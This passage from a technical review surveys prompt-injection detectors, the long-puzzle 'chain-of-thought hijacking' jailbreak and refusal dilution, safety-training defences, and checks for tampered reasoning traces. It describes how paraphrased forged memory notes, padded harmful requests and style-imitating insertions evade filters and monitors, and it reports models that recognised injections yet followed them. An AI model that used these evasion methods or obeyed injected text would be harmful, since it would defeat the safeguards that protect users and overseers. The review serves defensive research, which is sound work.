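No one has shown that the random-token probes withstand an adaptive attacker. Adding the sentence that defeated the direct question left the probes' detection rate at 100%, but that sentence was not designed to evade the probes. Edelman and colleagues did not search for wording that keeps the probe's score low while still fooling the model. An attacker with a copy of an open-weight model could. Rewording might also weaken the attack, as it did for Ye and colleagues' forgeries, but Mogford's results give reason to doubt that a lower probe score always means a weaker attack.

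The probes also miss any injection that doesn't disguise its source, such as an email's false rule about what counts as spam.

### Detectors that look for injections

Most other detectors that read activations look for an injection or its effects rather than a mismatch in roles. Task-drift probes, for example, look for activation changes that suggest the model has moved away from its original task.

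In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) compared five methods on Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, using 2,000 injections per model and 1,000 harmless inputs. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless input. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. They calculated AUROC separately for attacks that the model followed and attacks that failed.

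| Method and what it reads | Qwen, followed | Qwen, failed | Gemma, followed | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield: activations at the last token of the prompt | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| J-lens: concepts the model could put into words | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Attention Tracker: attention shifting away from the user's task | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Role probe: resemblance to system text | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
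| Exposure probe: activations just before the reply | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.62 |

PIShield and J-lens were better at detecting the attacks that failed. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easy for the model to recognise and therefore easy to refuse. The other three were better at detecting the attacks that worked, perhaps because they measure how much the injected text influences the reply. For an operator, missing an attack that would have failed matters much less than missing one that succeeds.

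A model that recognizes an injection doesn't always refuse to follow it. According to Gupta and Tembey, Dong and colleagues examined 634 Qwen3-8B turns in which their exposure probe had correctly flagged an injection. In 47% of them, the model explicitly noted the risk and then failed to defend against it.

This comparison is limited because Gupta and Tembey adapted the methods to a single prompt format and did not use the random-token version of the role probe. The two groups of attacks may also differ in wording or length. Gupta and Tembey cite earlier warnings of this kind, including Fomin's finding that probes can learn to recognise which dataset an example came from and then do much worse on a new dataset. Training on random text should make that shortcut harder to learn.

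In many of its products, Anthropic already runs probes that check each tool result before the model acts on it and flag content that looks like an injected instruction. A stronger setting called auto mode adds a classifier that blocks risky tool calls. The table gives success rates per attempt for models with reasoning on.

| Model and setting | Added safeguard | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
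| Claude Opus 5, coding | Probes | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | Probes | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | Probes | 0.54% | 0.25% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, computer use | Probes | 7.14% | 5.11% |
| Claude Opus 5, browser | Auto mode | 3.70% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser | Auto mode | 31.5% | 0.08% |

The probes alone helped unevenly. On Claude Mythos 5, they only lowered the attack success rate in coding tasks from 0.45% to 0.41%. Auto mode, which has two parts that an attack must get past, did far better, though in a different setting. All these tests used only attacks, so they don't measure the false-positive rate.

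### Classifiers for reasoning-style text

An operator without access to activations can still examine the text. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, built a classifier that checks notes before an agent stores them in its memory. It is the main part of a defence called SENTINEL, and it combines five signals, each between 0 and 1:

F = 0.2(s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅)

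The signal s₁ is high when a note reads like the agent's own decision log but comes from outside. The other signals respond when a note claims more earlier runs than the memory contains (s₂), uses stock phrases (s₃), reports an implausibly perfect record (s₄) or starts with a typical opening line (s₅). The classifier rejects a note if F is above 0.5. Because s₁ adds at most 0.2 to F, it can't trigger a rejection by itself. It also fails if the attacker can label a forged note as the agent's own, as the attacker could in this study.

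SENTINEL reduced the success rate of forged notes against a medical-records agent from 100% to 0% in 50 trials on each of three models. It took less than a millisecond per note and rejected none of 326 genuine ones. But the researchers acknowledged that it gave little protection against paraphrased forgeries.

Rahman and Kim confirmed this with their own version of SENTINEL. Reworded forgeries succeeded in 300 of 300 attempts on GPT-4o with the filter and 295 of 300 without it. The filter also blocked a third of legitimate shortcuts in their main test and half in another, because genuine audit notes use much the same phrases as forged ones. They also tried an anomaly detector that scored notes by their similarity to the agent's ordinary ones. Genuine notes scored 0.111 to 0.286 and reworded forgeries 0.100 to 0.294, so no threshold could separate them.

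Word lists may work slightly better against forged reasoning in a web page, because the attack often has to imitate the model's characteristic style to succeed. They would still be easy to evade, and an agent that reads about AI would often find the listed words in harmless text.

### Tracing an output to its cause

Another approach starts from what the model produced and looks for the input responsible. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, use attention weights, which indicate how much each token draws on earlier ones. Their method works in four steps:

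1. Divide the context into passages and select a random subset.
2. Measure how strongly the output attends to each token in those passages.
3. Score each passage by the average of its few highest weights, since most of its tokens carry little information.
4. Repeat with other subsets and average each passage's scores.

The random subsets help when an attacker has planted several copies of the same claim. The copies would divide the model's attention if they all appeared together, but some subsets will contain only one of them.

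On questions from HotpotQA, a dataset that requires combining several documents, AttnTrace found 95% of the injected passages, and 95% of the passages it flagged were injected. The earlier TracLLM method scored 80% on both measures and took more than 100 seconds per example, compared with about 10 for AttnTrace. Wang and colleagues report that AttnTrace withstood an attack optimised against it. A customer of a hosted model can run the method on an open-weight model instead, although that model may not attend to the same passages as the one that produced the output.

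AttnTrace is mainly a tool for investigating an attack afterwards, since it needs an output to explain. But an agent's proposed tool call is also an output, so an operator could pause a risky call and trace it before running it. The ten-second trace is too slow for every step but acceptable before a bank transfer. Wang and colleagues also improved injection detection by using the method to select the most influential passages in a long context and running a detector on those alone. A passage's influence doesn't show that it is hostile, because when there is no attack, the most influential passage is usually the one that contains the answer.

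### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose a company's agents read a million documents a month, 100 of them hostile, and a detector catches 99% of the hostile ones. If *h* is the hostile share, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the probability that a flagged document is hostile is:

P(hostile | flag) = hd / [hd + (1 − h)f]

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Attacks caught | Flags that are real attacks |
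|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 99 | 50% |

The number of hostile documents is invented, and the true figure will vary greatly between a company's own files and the open web. But when attacks are rare, the false-positive rate matters far more than a one-point gain in the detection rate. Small tests can't establish a false-positive rate this low. SENTINEL raised no false alarms on 326 notes, but its true rate could still be 0.9%, or about 9,000 false alarms in a million.

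False alarms also add up within a task. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless documents, an agent that reads 50 of them has a 5% chance of at least one false alarm. At a rate of 1%, the chance is 39%.

### What to do with a flag

When nine in ten flags are false, stopping the whole task at every flag would make an agent very annoying to use. The response to a flag should depend on what the agent can do next.

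If the agent is only summarising a web page, its software can remove the flagged passage and continue. A role probe scores every token, so it shows roughly where to cut. The summary should mention the removal, because the passage may have been harmless and important. The software should also discard any reasoning the model has already written about the passage.

Quarantine suits documents that the task requires. The software can pass the document to a model with no tools, as CaMeL does, or let the agent read it but withhold the ability to send messages, spend money or change files for the rest of the task. If the alarm was false, the user loses some convenience but no information.

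Blocking makes sense when the agent is about to do something irreversible that the flagged text could have prompted. The detector must then produce its score before the action runs. As Gupta and Tembey point out, a detector that needs part of the model's reply can't stop the reply from starting, though it may still be able to stop a tool call.

Asking the user works only if it happens rarely, since people who see many false warnings start approving everything. One way to limit these warnings is to ask only when a flag coincides with a risky action. If one in 50 false alarms did, the company in the example would show its users 20 false warnings a month instead of 1,000. The warning should come from the software, not the agent, and show the flagged passage, its source and the proposed action.

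## Long benign padding and the weakening of refusals

A user can surround a forbidden request with long, harmless work, such as a puzzle, which changes what the model reasons about. The model may spend several minutes on the puzzle and then carry out a request it would have refused if sent alone. A detector that compares each passage's source with its role doesn't catch this, because the user typed the whole message and the model wrote all of its own reasoning.

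### The attack on models from 2025

In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested this attack on 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. They compared it with H-CoT and AutoRAN, the two earlier attacks that exploit readable reasoning.

| Model | Long padding | H-CoT | AutoRAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 60% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 94% | 65% | 47% |
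| Grok 3 Mini | 100% | 66% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94% | 11% | 5% |

The attack also succeeded 100% of the time on DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and Seed 1.6 Thinking. These rates don't isolate the effect of length, because the attack also embeds the request in the puzzle and revises prompts that fail.

A pilot study came closer to testing length alone. The researchers gave 100 harmful requests to s1-32B, an open-weight reasoning model. The model complied with 27% when they cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned as usual, and 80% when the prompt encouraged long step-by-step reasoning. The third condition differed in more than length, though, since asking for detailed reasoning may itself make a model more likely to comply.

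Newer models resist many other jailbreaks much better, though not uniformly. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models out of 100 for resistance to PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request. Claude 4.5 scored 96, GPT-5 scored 75 and Gemini 3 scored 20. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), attacks using a single persuasive message succeeded in 3.00% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.42% on Claude Fable 5, but in 7.63% on the later Fable 5.1. None of these figures measures the effect of long padding, so they don't show whether newer models still have this weakness.

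### How a puzzle might dilute a refusal

Zhao and colleagues call their explanation "refusal dilution". They studied it mainly in Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model whose activations they could read and change.

They first averaged the model's activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is the refusal direction. With *v* as this direction, scaled to length 1, and *h* as the activations at the last token of the input, the strength of the refusal signal is:

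R = h · v

Removing this direction from the activations raised the model's compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%. Adding it lowered compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%. The direction therefore affects whether the model refuses, rather than only predicting it.

Next, the researchers put the same puzzle before every request and cut the model's puzzle reasoning to six lengths, from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. As the puzzle reasoning got longer, R fell for harmful requests, most strongly in the later layers, but hardly changed for harmless ones.

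They then looked for a cause in the model's attention, which is controlled at each layer by many small components called attention heads. They measured the ratio of attention on the prompt's harmful words to attention on the puzzle. This ratio fell as the reasoning grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, particularly in layers 15 to 35, even though the words of the prompt stayed the same.

Finally, they picked the 60 heads in those layers where the ratio fell most consistently. Removing six of these heads weakened the refusal signal more than removing six random ones, and heads in layers 15 to 23 mattered more than later ones.

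The experiments support different parts of the explanation to different degrees:

| Claim | Type of evidence | Where |
|---|---|---|
| The refusal direction controls refusals | Causal: changing it changes the answers | Qwen3-14B |
| Longer puzzle reasoning weakens the signal | Causal for the signal, since the researchers set the length | Qwen3-14B, with a similar pattern in gpt-oss-20b |
| Attention moving away from the harmful words weakens the signal | Correlational: both change with length | Qwen3-14B |
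| Certain heads help maintain the signal | Causal for the signal, but without a test of the answers | Qwen3-14B |
| Dilution explains the attack on large hosted models | No direct evidence | – |

Nobody tested the link between the heads and the attack by restoring attention to the harmful words during a long puzzle and checking whether the model would refuse again. The attention measurements also stop at 4,000 tokens, well short of the longest traces.

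In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern when they trained a probe to predict refusals and applied it at every point in the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the refusal score rose and stayed high for nearly the whole trace, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, where the reasoning ends and the answer begins. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop. The researchers traced the drop to attention heads that suppress refusal, and removing 3% of the heads brought attack success below 10%.

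The two accounts are compatible, since a model can have some heads that support refusal and others that suppress it. Yin and colleagues used direct and disguised harmful requests without a long puzzle, so their models may have failed for another reason. The difference still matters to a defender, because a monitor that checked only the middle of the trace could detect a gradual decline but would miss a sudden drop at the end.

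### When more reasoning helps

Zhao and colleagues' results seem to contradict earlier work by OpenAI. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer and found that the success rate of many attacks fell towards zero, with some important exceptions.

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on 12 open-weight models. They set budgets of 100 to 16,000 reasoning tokens, ended the reasoning when it reached the budget, and prompted the model to continue if it stopped early. As the budget grew, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of injected instructions to ignoring about 75%, and from protecting a secret in the prompt about 60% of the time to about 80%. But refusals of plainly harmful requests stayed about the same,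 at around 70% on Qwen3-8B.

In the injection tests, the prompt explicitly told the model to ignore instructions in the data, and longer reasoning gave the model more opportunity to apply that rule. A harmful request may come with no such rule, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the request's ambiguity limits how much extra reasoning can help. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) adds that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already robust, especially when the attack resembles their training data.

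Zhao and colleagues also varied the reasoning effort on GPT-5-mini. Their attack succeeded 72% of the time at minimal effort, 76% at low and 68% at high. With only 50 requests per setting, the differences could easily be chance. The results are evidence against relying on higher effort as a defence. They also fit poorly with a simple version of refusal dilution, which would predict more successes at high effort, though the researchers point out that the effort setting may not control the length of the trace very closely.

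The content of the reasoning probably matters more than its length. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 100 harmful requests it had refused, pushing its activations away from refusal. The model complied with 39% of the requests when it kept its original reasoning and with 70% when it had no reasoning, so the original reasoning was helping it refuse. When the model wrote new reasoning under the same push, it complied with 94%. With that new reasoning but without the push, it still complied with 48%.

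Extra reasoning about whether to help can therefore strengthen a refusal, but thousands of tokens of reasoning about a puzzle give the model no new reason to refuse. An operator who raises the reasoning effort can't be sure which kind of reasoning the model will add.

### Separating length from complexity

A padded request is both longer and more complicated than a plain one. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues varied length and complexity separately in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026). They placed 100 harmful requests in up to 64,000 tokens of text from books. In one version, each request appeared in full. In the others, it appeared only as incomplete pieces, from which the model had to infer the request.

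The table shows the share of safe responses. The figures for requests in pieces are averages over three ways of dividing them.

| Model | Full request, no padding | Full request, 64,000 tokens | In pieces, no padding | In pieces, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 85% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 81% | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 71% |
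| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 98% | 91% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 96% | 35% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 55% | 27% | 6% |
| Average of all 15 models | 100% | 95% | 55% | 42% |

Length alone had little effect on most models' refusals, but it had a large effect on Gemini 3 Flash's. Refusals weakened far more when models had to infer the harmful request, even without padding, and padding weakened them somewhat further. The figures also understate unsafe behavior, because a response counted as unsafe only if it fully carried out the harmful request.

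The models could usually reconstruct the divided requests. When Fu and colleagues split harmless requests in the same ways, gpt-oss-20b reconstructed at least 95% of them at every length. With harmful requests in the hardest arrangement at 64,000 tokens, only 40% of its responses were safe. In the rest, the model had evidently worked out the request without checking whether it should comply.

More reasoning helped here. With 64,000 tokens of padding, the share of safe responses from gpt-oss-120b rose from 12% at low effort to 40% at medium and 63% at high. Traces from gpt-oss-20b suggest that longer reasoning helps the model recognise harm. With 16,000 tokens of padding, it failed to do so in 73% of cases at low effort and 13% at high effort. Its traces averaged 311 characters at low effort and 3,884 at high, so even the high-effort traces were far shorter than the 47,000 tokens in Zhao and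 colleagues' tests. Extending a very short trace to about a page may help a model notice harm, but extending it to tens of thousands of tokens may not help further.

The model in this study also read the padding, whereas a puzzle makes the model write it. The results therefore show that long input often does not weaken refusals, but they do not show whether very long reasoning does.

Padding affects agents less predictably. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave agents harmful tasks followed by up to 200,000 tokens of random text. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of tasks without padding and 40% with the most padding. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80% to 10% according to the paper's summary of results, but only by half according to its detailed discussion. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high.

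Fewer refusals did not always mean more harm, because long padding also made some models worse at completing tasks. With 200,000 tokens of padding, Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete even harmless tasks, and GPT-4.1-nano's score on them fell from 80% to 40%. Where refusals rose, some of the increase may have come from the same loss of ability. Operators who test long inputs should therefore record both whether the agent refused and whether it completed the harmful task.

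### A simple model of dilution

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAPO*, give a mathematical account of why a complicated prompt needs more reasoning about safety. They treat a prompt as an equal mixture of one harmful goal, c₀, and *k* harmless concepts:

x₀ = (c₀ + c₁ + … + cₖ) / (k + 1)

The model's safety mechanism, *w*, responds to the harmful goal with strength δ and doesn't respond to the other concepts. Its response to the whole prompt is therefore:

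w · x₀ = δ / (k + 1)

The model refuses only if the response reaches δ, the level that the bare request would produce. Each step of reasoning that correctly identifies the harmful goal strengthens the response by an amount that depends on a constant, η. After *t* such steps, the response is:

[δ + ηt(1 − δ)] / (k + 1)

Setting this to at least δ gives the number of safety steps the model needs:

t ≥ δk / [η(1 − δ)]

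If δ and η are both 0.5, for example, the model needs two safety steps for every harmless concept:

| Harmless concepts | Response without safety reasoning | Safety steps needed to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 8 |
| 9 | 0.05 | 18 |
| 19 | 0.025 | 38 |

Wei and colleagues derive this result for a simplified, linear form of attention, in which reading the safety steps has the same effect as one small training update. They also assume that the concepts don't overlap and that every safety step identifies the real goal. Most language models use nonlinear attention, so the exact proportion shouldn't be taken literally.

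The refusal threshold is also too strict. A single harmless concept already lowers the response to half of what a refusal requires, so any extra topic should stop a model that doesn't reason about safety from refusing. But Fu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, still gave safe responses to 91% of full requests surrounded by 64,000 tokens of book text.

The formula also describes a different kind of dilution from the one Zhao and colleagues measured. It counts concepts in the prompt and leaves out reasoning unrelated to safety, so under the formula 47,000 tokens of puzzle reasoning would have no effect on the response. It is more useful for explaining the effect of complexity than the effect of length.

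### Training a model to match its caution to the task

Wei and colleagues found the expected pattern in Qwen3-1.7B. As attacks became more complex, successful ones more common, and traces longer, a smaller part of each trace dealt with safety:

| Attack complexity | Average reasoning tokens | Safety share, refused | Safety share, attack succeeded | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 371 | 55% | 27% | 9% |
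| Medium | 712 | 42% | 19% | 36% |
| High | 1,096 | 25% | 6% | 58% |

This is only a correlation. The researchers counted a sentence as safety reasoning if it contained a word such as "harm", "risk" or "cannot". A model that is already going to refuse will produce more of those words, so the refusal may explain the safety share as much as the safety share explains the refusal.

RAPO, short for risk-aware preference optimisation, trains a model to reason about safety in proportion to the complexity of the request. It has two stages:

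1. The model learns from examples to begin its reasoning with a paragraph about safety. The instructions for writing these examples ask for two or three sentences for a direct request, four to six for an indirect one, and at least eight for a complex one. Harmless requests get a safety paragraph too, so that the model doesn't learn to write one only when a prompt looks dangerous.
2. The model then generates several responses to each prompt, and training favours those with the highest combined reward.

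The reward is:

A = R(safety paragraph) + G(answer)

R is 1 if the length and depth of the safety paragraph suit the request, 0 if it is too brief or too long, and −1 if it contains something other than safety reasoning. G is 1 for refusing a harmful request or helping with a harmless one, and −1 otherwise. Refusing a harmful request therefore scores a total of 2 after a suitable paragraph and 1 after one that is too brief, while helping with a harmful request after a suitable paragraph scores 0. A copy of the original model acts as the judge.

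The tests used WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, and XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Model | WildJailbreak attack success, before → after | XSTest requests answered, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.3% → 7.4% | 99.2% → 90.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.9% → 15.8% | 97.6% → 91.2% |
| DeepSeek distilled, 1.5B | 68.7% → 5.6% | 96.0% → 93.6% |

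With the best competing method, 17% to 21% of the WildJailbreak attacks succeeded. RAPO lowered general knowledge scores by less than three points. When another model kept rewriting the requests, attacks succeeded 14% to 19% of the time on the two smaller models. The attacking model had only 1.7 billion parameters, so a stronger one would probably succeed more often.

The safety-paragraph reward contributed less than the method's name suggests. On Qwen3-1.7B, the first stage alone lowered attack success on WildJailbreak to 36.1%. Adding only the reward for the paragraph lowered it to 34.4%, compared with 22.3% for adding only the reward for the answer and 15.8% for adding both. The judge's instructions tie complexity closely to the number of sentences in the prompt, so the model may have learned to write more about safety for long prompts, even simple ones.

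Wei and colleagues did not test the long-puzzle attack. RAPO's safety paragraph comes before the rest of the reasoning, which could help the model detect the harmful request before it starts on the puzzle. But if the refusal signal fades as the puzzle reasoning gets longer, a paragraph written 40,000 tokens earlier may have little influence on the answer.

Other safety training has reduced usefulness much more. Fu and colleagues tested two methods, SafePATH and STAR-1, on a 7-billion-parameter model. Safe responses to requests split into pieces rose from 34% to 82% with SafePATH and to 55% with STAR-1. However, refusals of harmless XSTest requests also rose, from under 2% to 41% with SafePATH and to 36% with STAR-1.

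### Defences against padding

Most of the evidence for these defences comes from other jailbreaks, so their value against a long puzzle is partly a matter of inference.

| Defence | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Judging the request without its padding | Tested on other jailbreaks |
| Training the model to treat a disguised request like the bare one | Tested on rewritten requests, including by adaptive attackers |
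| Restating the request just before the answer | Proposed here as an extension of an existing defence; untested |
| Monitoring the refusal signal | Proposed for padding; a related method tested on direct requests |
| Limiting the length of reasoning | Tested, with mixed results |
| Checking the output | Widely used; effect on padding attacks untested |

The most direct defence extracts the underlying request and judges it alone. *SAID* (2025) describes a version for long inputs that splits the input into segments, has the model summarise the request in each, and tests these requests separately. If any of them triggers a refusal, it rejects the whole input. According to *Reactivating Alignment* (2026), extracting the intent makes jailbreaks easier to distinguish from harmless prompts, and more precise extraction gives better protection.

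This should work well when the padding surrounds a complete request, since the judge never has to solve the puzzle. It is less promising for the requests that Fu and colleagues divided into pieces, because there may be nothing to refuse in any single segment. The model that extracts the request also has to read the padding, so an attacker could try to mislead it too.

Training can build the same idea into the model. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, paired plain harmful requests with disguised versions and trained the model to have the same activations for both. The loss is:

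L = Σ ‖h(disguised) − h₀(plain)‖²

Here *h* is the activations of the model being trained and *h₀* those of the original model. The sum covers every layer at the roughly six tokens just before the reasoning starts. These tokens are the same in both versions, so the method works even when the two requests share no words.

After this training, fixed jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time on four of five open-weight reasoning models. Attackers trained against each model succeeded nearly every time before the training, and almost never afterwards on three of the five. General knowledge scores fell by a few points. The trained model could still refuse after the researchers replaced its reasoning with a compliant trace, which is especially relevant to padding. However, the training acts before the reasoning begins, and nobody has checked whether its effect survives tens of thousands of tokens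 of puzzle-solving.

Restating the request is an option that takes less compute. *CCFC* (2025) extracts the core request, places it both before and after the full prompt, and also judges the core request alone. Hadeliya and colleagues' results give some indirect support for putting the request at the end, since agents completed tasks better when the padding came before the task than after it.

In a puzzle attack, though, most of the padding is in the reasoning, which comes after the prompt. To put the request close to the answer, the operator's software would have to restate the request after the reasoning ends, which means writing into the model's turn, as prefill does. An operator running an open-weight model can do this, but a customer of a hosted model usually can't.

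Zhao and colleagues propose, but did not test, monitoring the refusal signal across layers and training the model to keep that signal strong and to keep attending to the harmful words. The closest tested method is in *REACT* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). A simple classifier reads the activations at the third token of the reasoning. If they look like those for a harmful request, the software adds a vector to them once, which pushes the model towards a safe response. The model then continues normally.

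On an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, this raised the share of harmful requests that got both safe reasoning and a safe answer from 29% to 82%. Refusals of harmless requests stayed at about 5%. Nearly all of the benefit came from changing the next word of the reasoning, which changed the rest of the trace. The same change had much less effect when made a few tokens later. The method is therefore poorly suited to a slow weakening of refusals during a long puzzle, and the opening words of such a trace would probably be about the puzzle anyway.

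A monitor for padding would have to read the signal repeatedly, including at the end of the reasoning, where Yin and colleagues found that it drops. It should also check the text of the reasoning, not only the activations, because Yang, Meier and colleagues found that compliant reasoning kept about half of its effect after they stopped altering the activations.

The evidence conflicts on whether limiting the length of reasoning strengthens refusals. Shortening the reasoning made s1-32B comply less often in the pilot, and Yin and colleagues also saw more refusals when they clipped it. Yet Fu and colleagues' models were much safer with more reasoning, and GPT-5-mini's effort setting made no clear difference. A strict limit would also hurt performance on the difficult problems for which people use reasoning models. A very high limit, or an extra check when a trace becomes unusually long, would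 have much smaller drawbacks.

Length poses a separate risk for services that show the reasoning to users. If every token has at least a small chance *p* of revealing something harmful, Wu and colleagues point out that the chance of at least one such token in *L* tokens is at least:

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

If *p* is one in 10,000, that probability is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In tests of injected instructions, the share of clean traces from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell from about 90% to below 20% over that range.

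Checking the output doesn't require knowing why the model complied. *MT-JailBench* (2026) distinguishes defences that process the prompt from those that process the response, by rewriting it, filtering parts of it or replacing it with a refusal. A separate checker that receives only the answer isn't exposed to the puzzle used as padding, so the length of the model's reasoning can't weaken the checker's judgement. For an agent, the checker has to examine each proposed action before the software carries it out, and where users can read the reasoning, it has to check the reasoning too.

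Operators can't count on a jailbreak to degrade the model's answer. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking lost almost no accuracy on four of five benchmarks across nearly all of 28 jailbreaks. Checking answers is also harder in deployment than in these studies, where the judges were often given the original harmful request. A deployed checker may have to recognise the harm from the answer alone, and an attacker can ask for that answer in the vocabulary of the puzzle. Giving the checker the extracted request too would make this disguise less useful.

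## Checking whether a reasoning trace has been altered

After an agent behaves strangely, or before someone resumes a saved run, an investigator may want to know whether the logged reasoning is what the model wrote. The investigator can compare the trace with a protected record, ask the model whether it wrote the text, or have an independent auditor read it.

When a record of the trace exists, such as a provider's cryptographic tag or an operator's own log, the best check is to compare the trace with it. This comparison detects even a single changed character and doesn't depend on any model's judgement. But the software has to make the record as the tokens leave the model. It also has to keep text the caller supplied separate from text the model generated, because otherwise a prefilled opening looks just like the rest of the trace. Many traces, such as those in a downloaded log, have no usable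 record.

### What models notice in their own reasoning

Asking the model whether its trace has been altered is easy but unreliable. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested four large open-weight models on science questions, a broad academic exam and competition mathematics. They took a trace the model had written, either edited it or left it unchanged, and put it back into the reasoning channel. They also warned the model that someone might have modified it.

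In some tests, the model received a complete trace and only had to judge whether it had been altered. In others, it received the first half of a trace, finished the reasoning, answered the question and then gave its verdict. Half of the traces in these tests were genuine, so guessing would score 50%. In a separate test, the researchers told the model what kind of edit they had made and asked where it was.

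| Edit | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting one irrelevant sentence | After, during, locating | The easiest to detect; models located it 43–90% of the time on the academic exam |
| Replacing the trace with another model's | After, during | Usually close to chance, sometimes below it |
| Deleting the second half | After | Mostly no clear difference from chance on science and the academic exam |
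| Paraphrasing the whole passage | During | Usually close to chance, sometimes below it |
| Removing one step | Locating | Correct less than 10% of the time on the academic exam |
| Paraphrasing one step | Locating | Correct less than 10% of the time on the academic exam |

A model has to score about 57% on 200 exam questions, or about 68% on the 30 mathematics problems, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The models may therefore have a slight ability that the study couldn't detect, but it would be too slight to rely on. Failing to notice a complete replacement is more worrying than failing to notice a paraphrase, which may do little harm because the meaning stays the same.

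The irrelevant sentence was about the Amazon rainforest, which is easy to notice in a chemistry problem. When the inserted sentence was instead related to the problem but didn't follow from the previous step, accuracy fell well below 50%. Half the traces were genuine, so the models must have flagged genuine traces more often than altered ones.

Models detected changes to other models' traces about as well as changes to their own, so they seem to look for anything odd rather than for their own style. Kimi K2.5, for example, spotted a deletion because the trace discussed options A to G and then jumped to I. A careful attacker would not leave such a gap. Without the warning, the models did no better than chance.

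Napa and colleagues could not test the leading proprietary models, which don't accept prefilled reasoning. They tested other models as released, without further training that might improve detection.

### How the question changes the answer

Some proprietary models did better in a related study. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models about harmless preferences, such as indie games versus blockbusters, and kept the questions that a model always answered the same way. They then inserted text favouring the other option into the model's thinking, the start of its answer or an earlier turn. They let the model continue, then asked it whether all of its text was its own.

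Claude Opus 4.5 detected about a third of the insertions in its thinking or at the start of its answer, but only 9% of insertions in an earlier turn. It never misidentified its own text as inserted.

That result may not carry over to hidden reasoning. The researchers couldn't write into Claude's real reasoning channel, so they put a thinking block with visible tags in the answer. When Opus 4.5 explained why it had flagged one of these blocks, it cited the odd structure, mainly the visible tag, 97% of the time.

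Style was another important cue for detecting insertions, but an attacker can imitate it. When the inserted text imitated five samples of the model's own writing, Opus 4.5's detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for thinking and from 35% to zero for the start of an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 89% to 4% for thinking and from 66% to 3% for the start of an answer. Some models missed even obvious changes of style. DeepSeek V3 flagged none of 2,076 insertions rewritten in pirate dialect.

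The wording of the question also mattered a great deal. To measure this on coding transcripts, the researchers used balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ [share of altered texts flagged + share of genuine texts accepted]

Here "altered" means a different model wrote the transcript. The first version of the prompt asked whether the messages were the model's own or inserted. The second asked whether the model had written every word, but did not mention insertion. The third described a prefill attack and told the model to think carefully before answering. The fourth explained how such attacks work and listed signs to look for, but asked for an immediate answer.

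| Model | Own or inserted? | Every word yours? | Think first | Signs listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 54% | 52% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 53% | 78% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 77% | 81% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 42% | 55% | 58% |

No wording was best for every model, or even for the same model on every task. Having Opus 4.5 think before answering lowered its score on coding transcripts from 80% to 52%, but raised its score for inserted thinking on the preference questions from 72% to 96%. Investigators therefore can't assume that a question that works well in one setting will work in another.

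### Unprompted reactions

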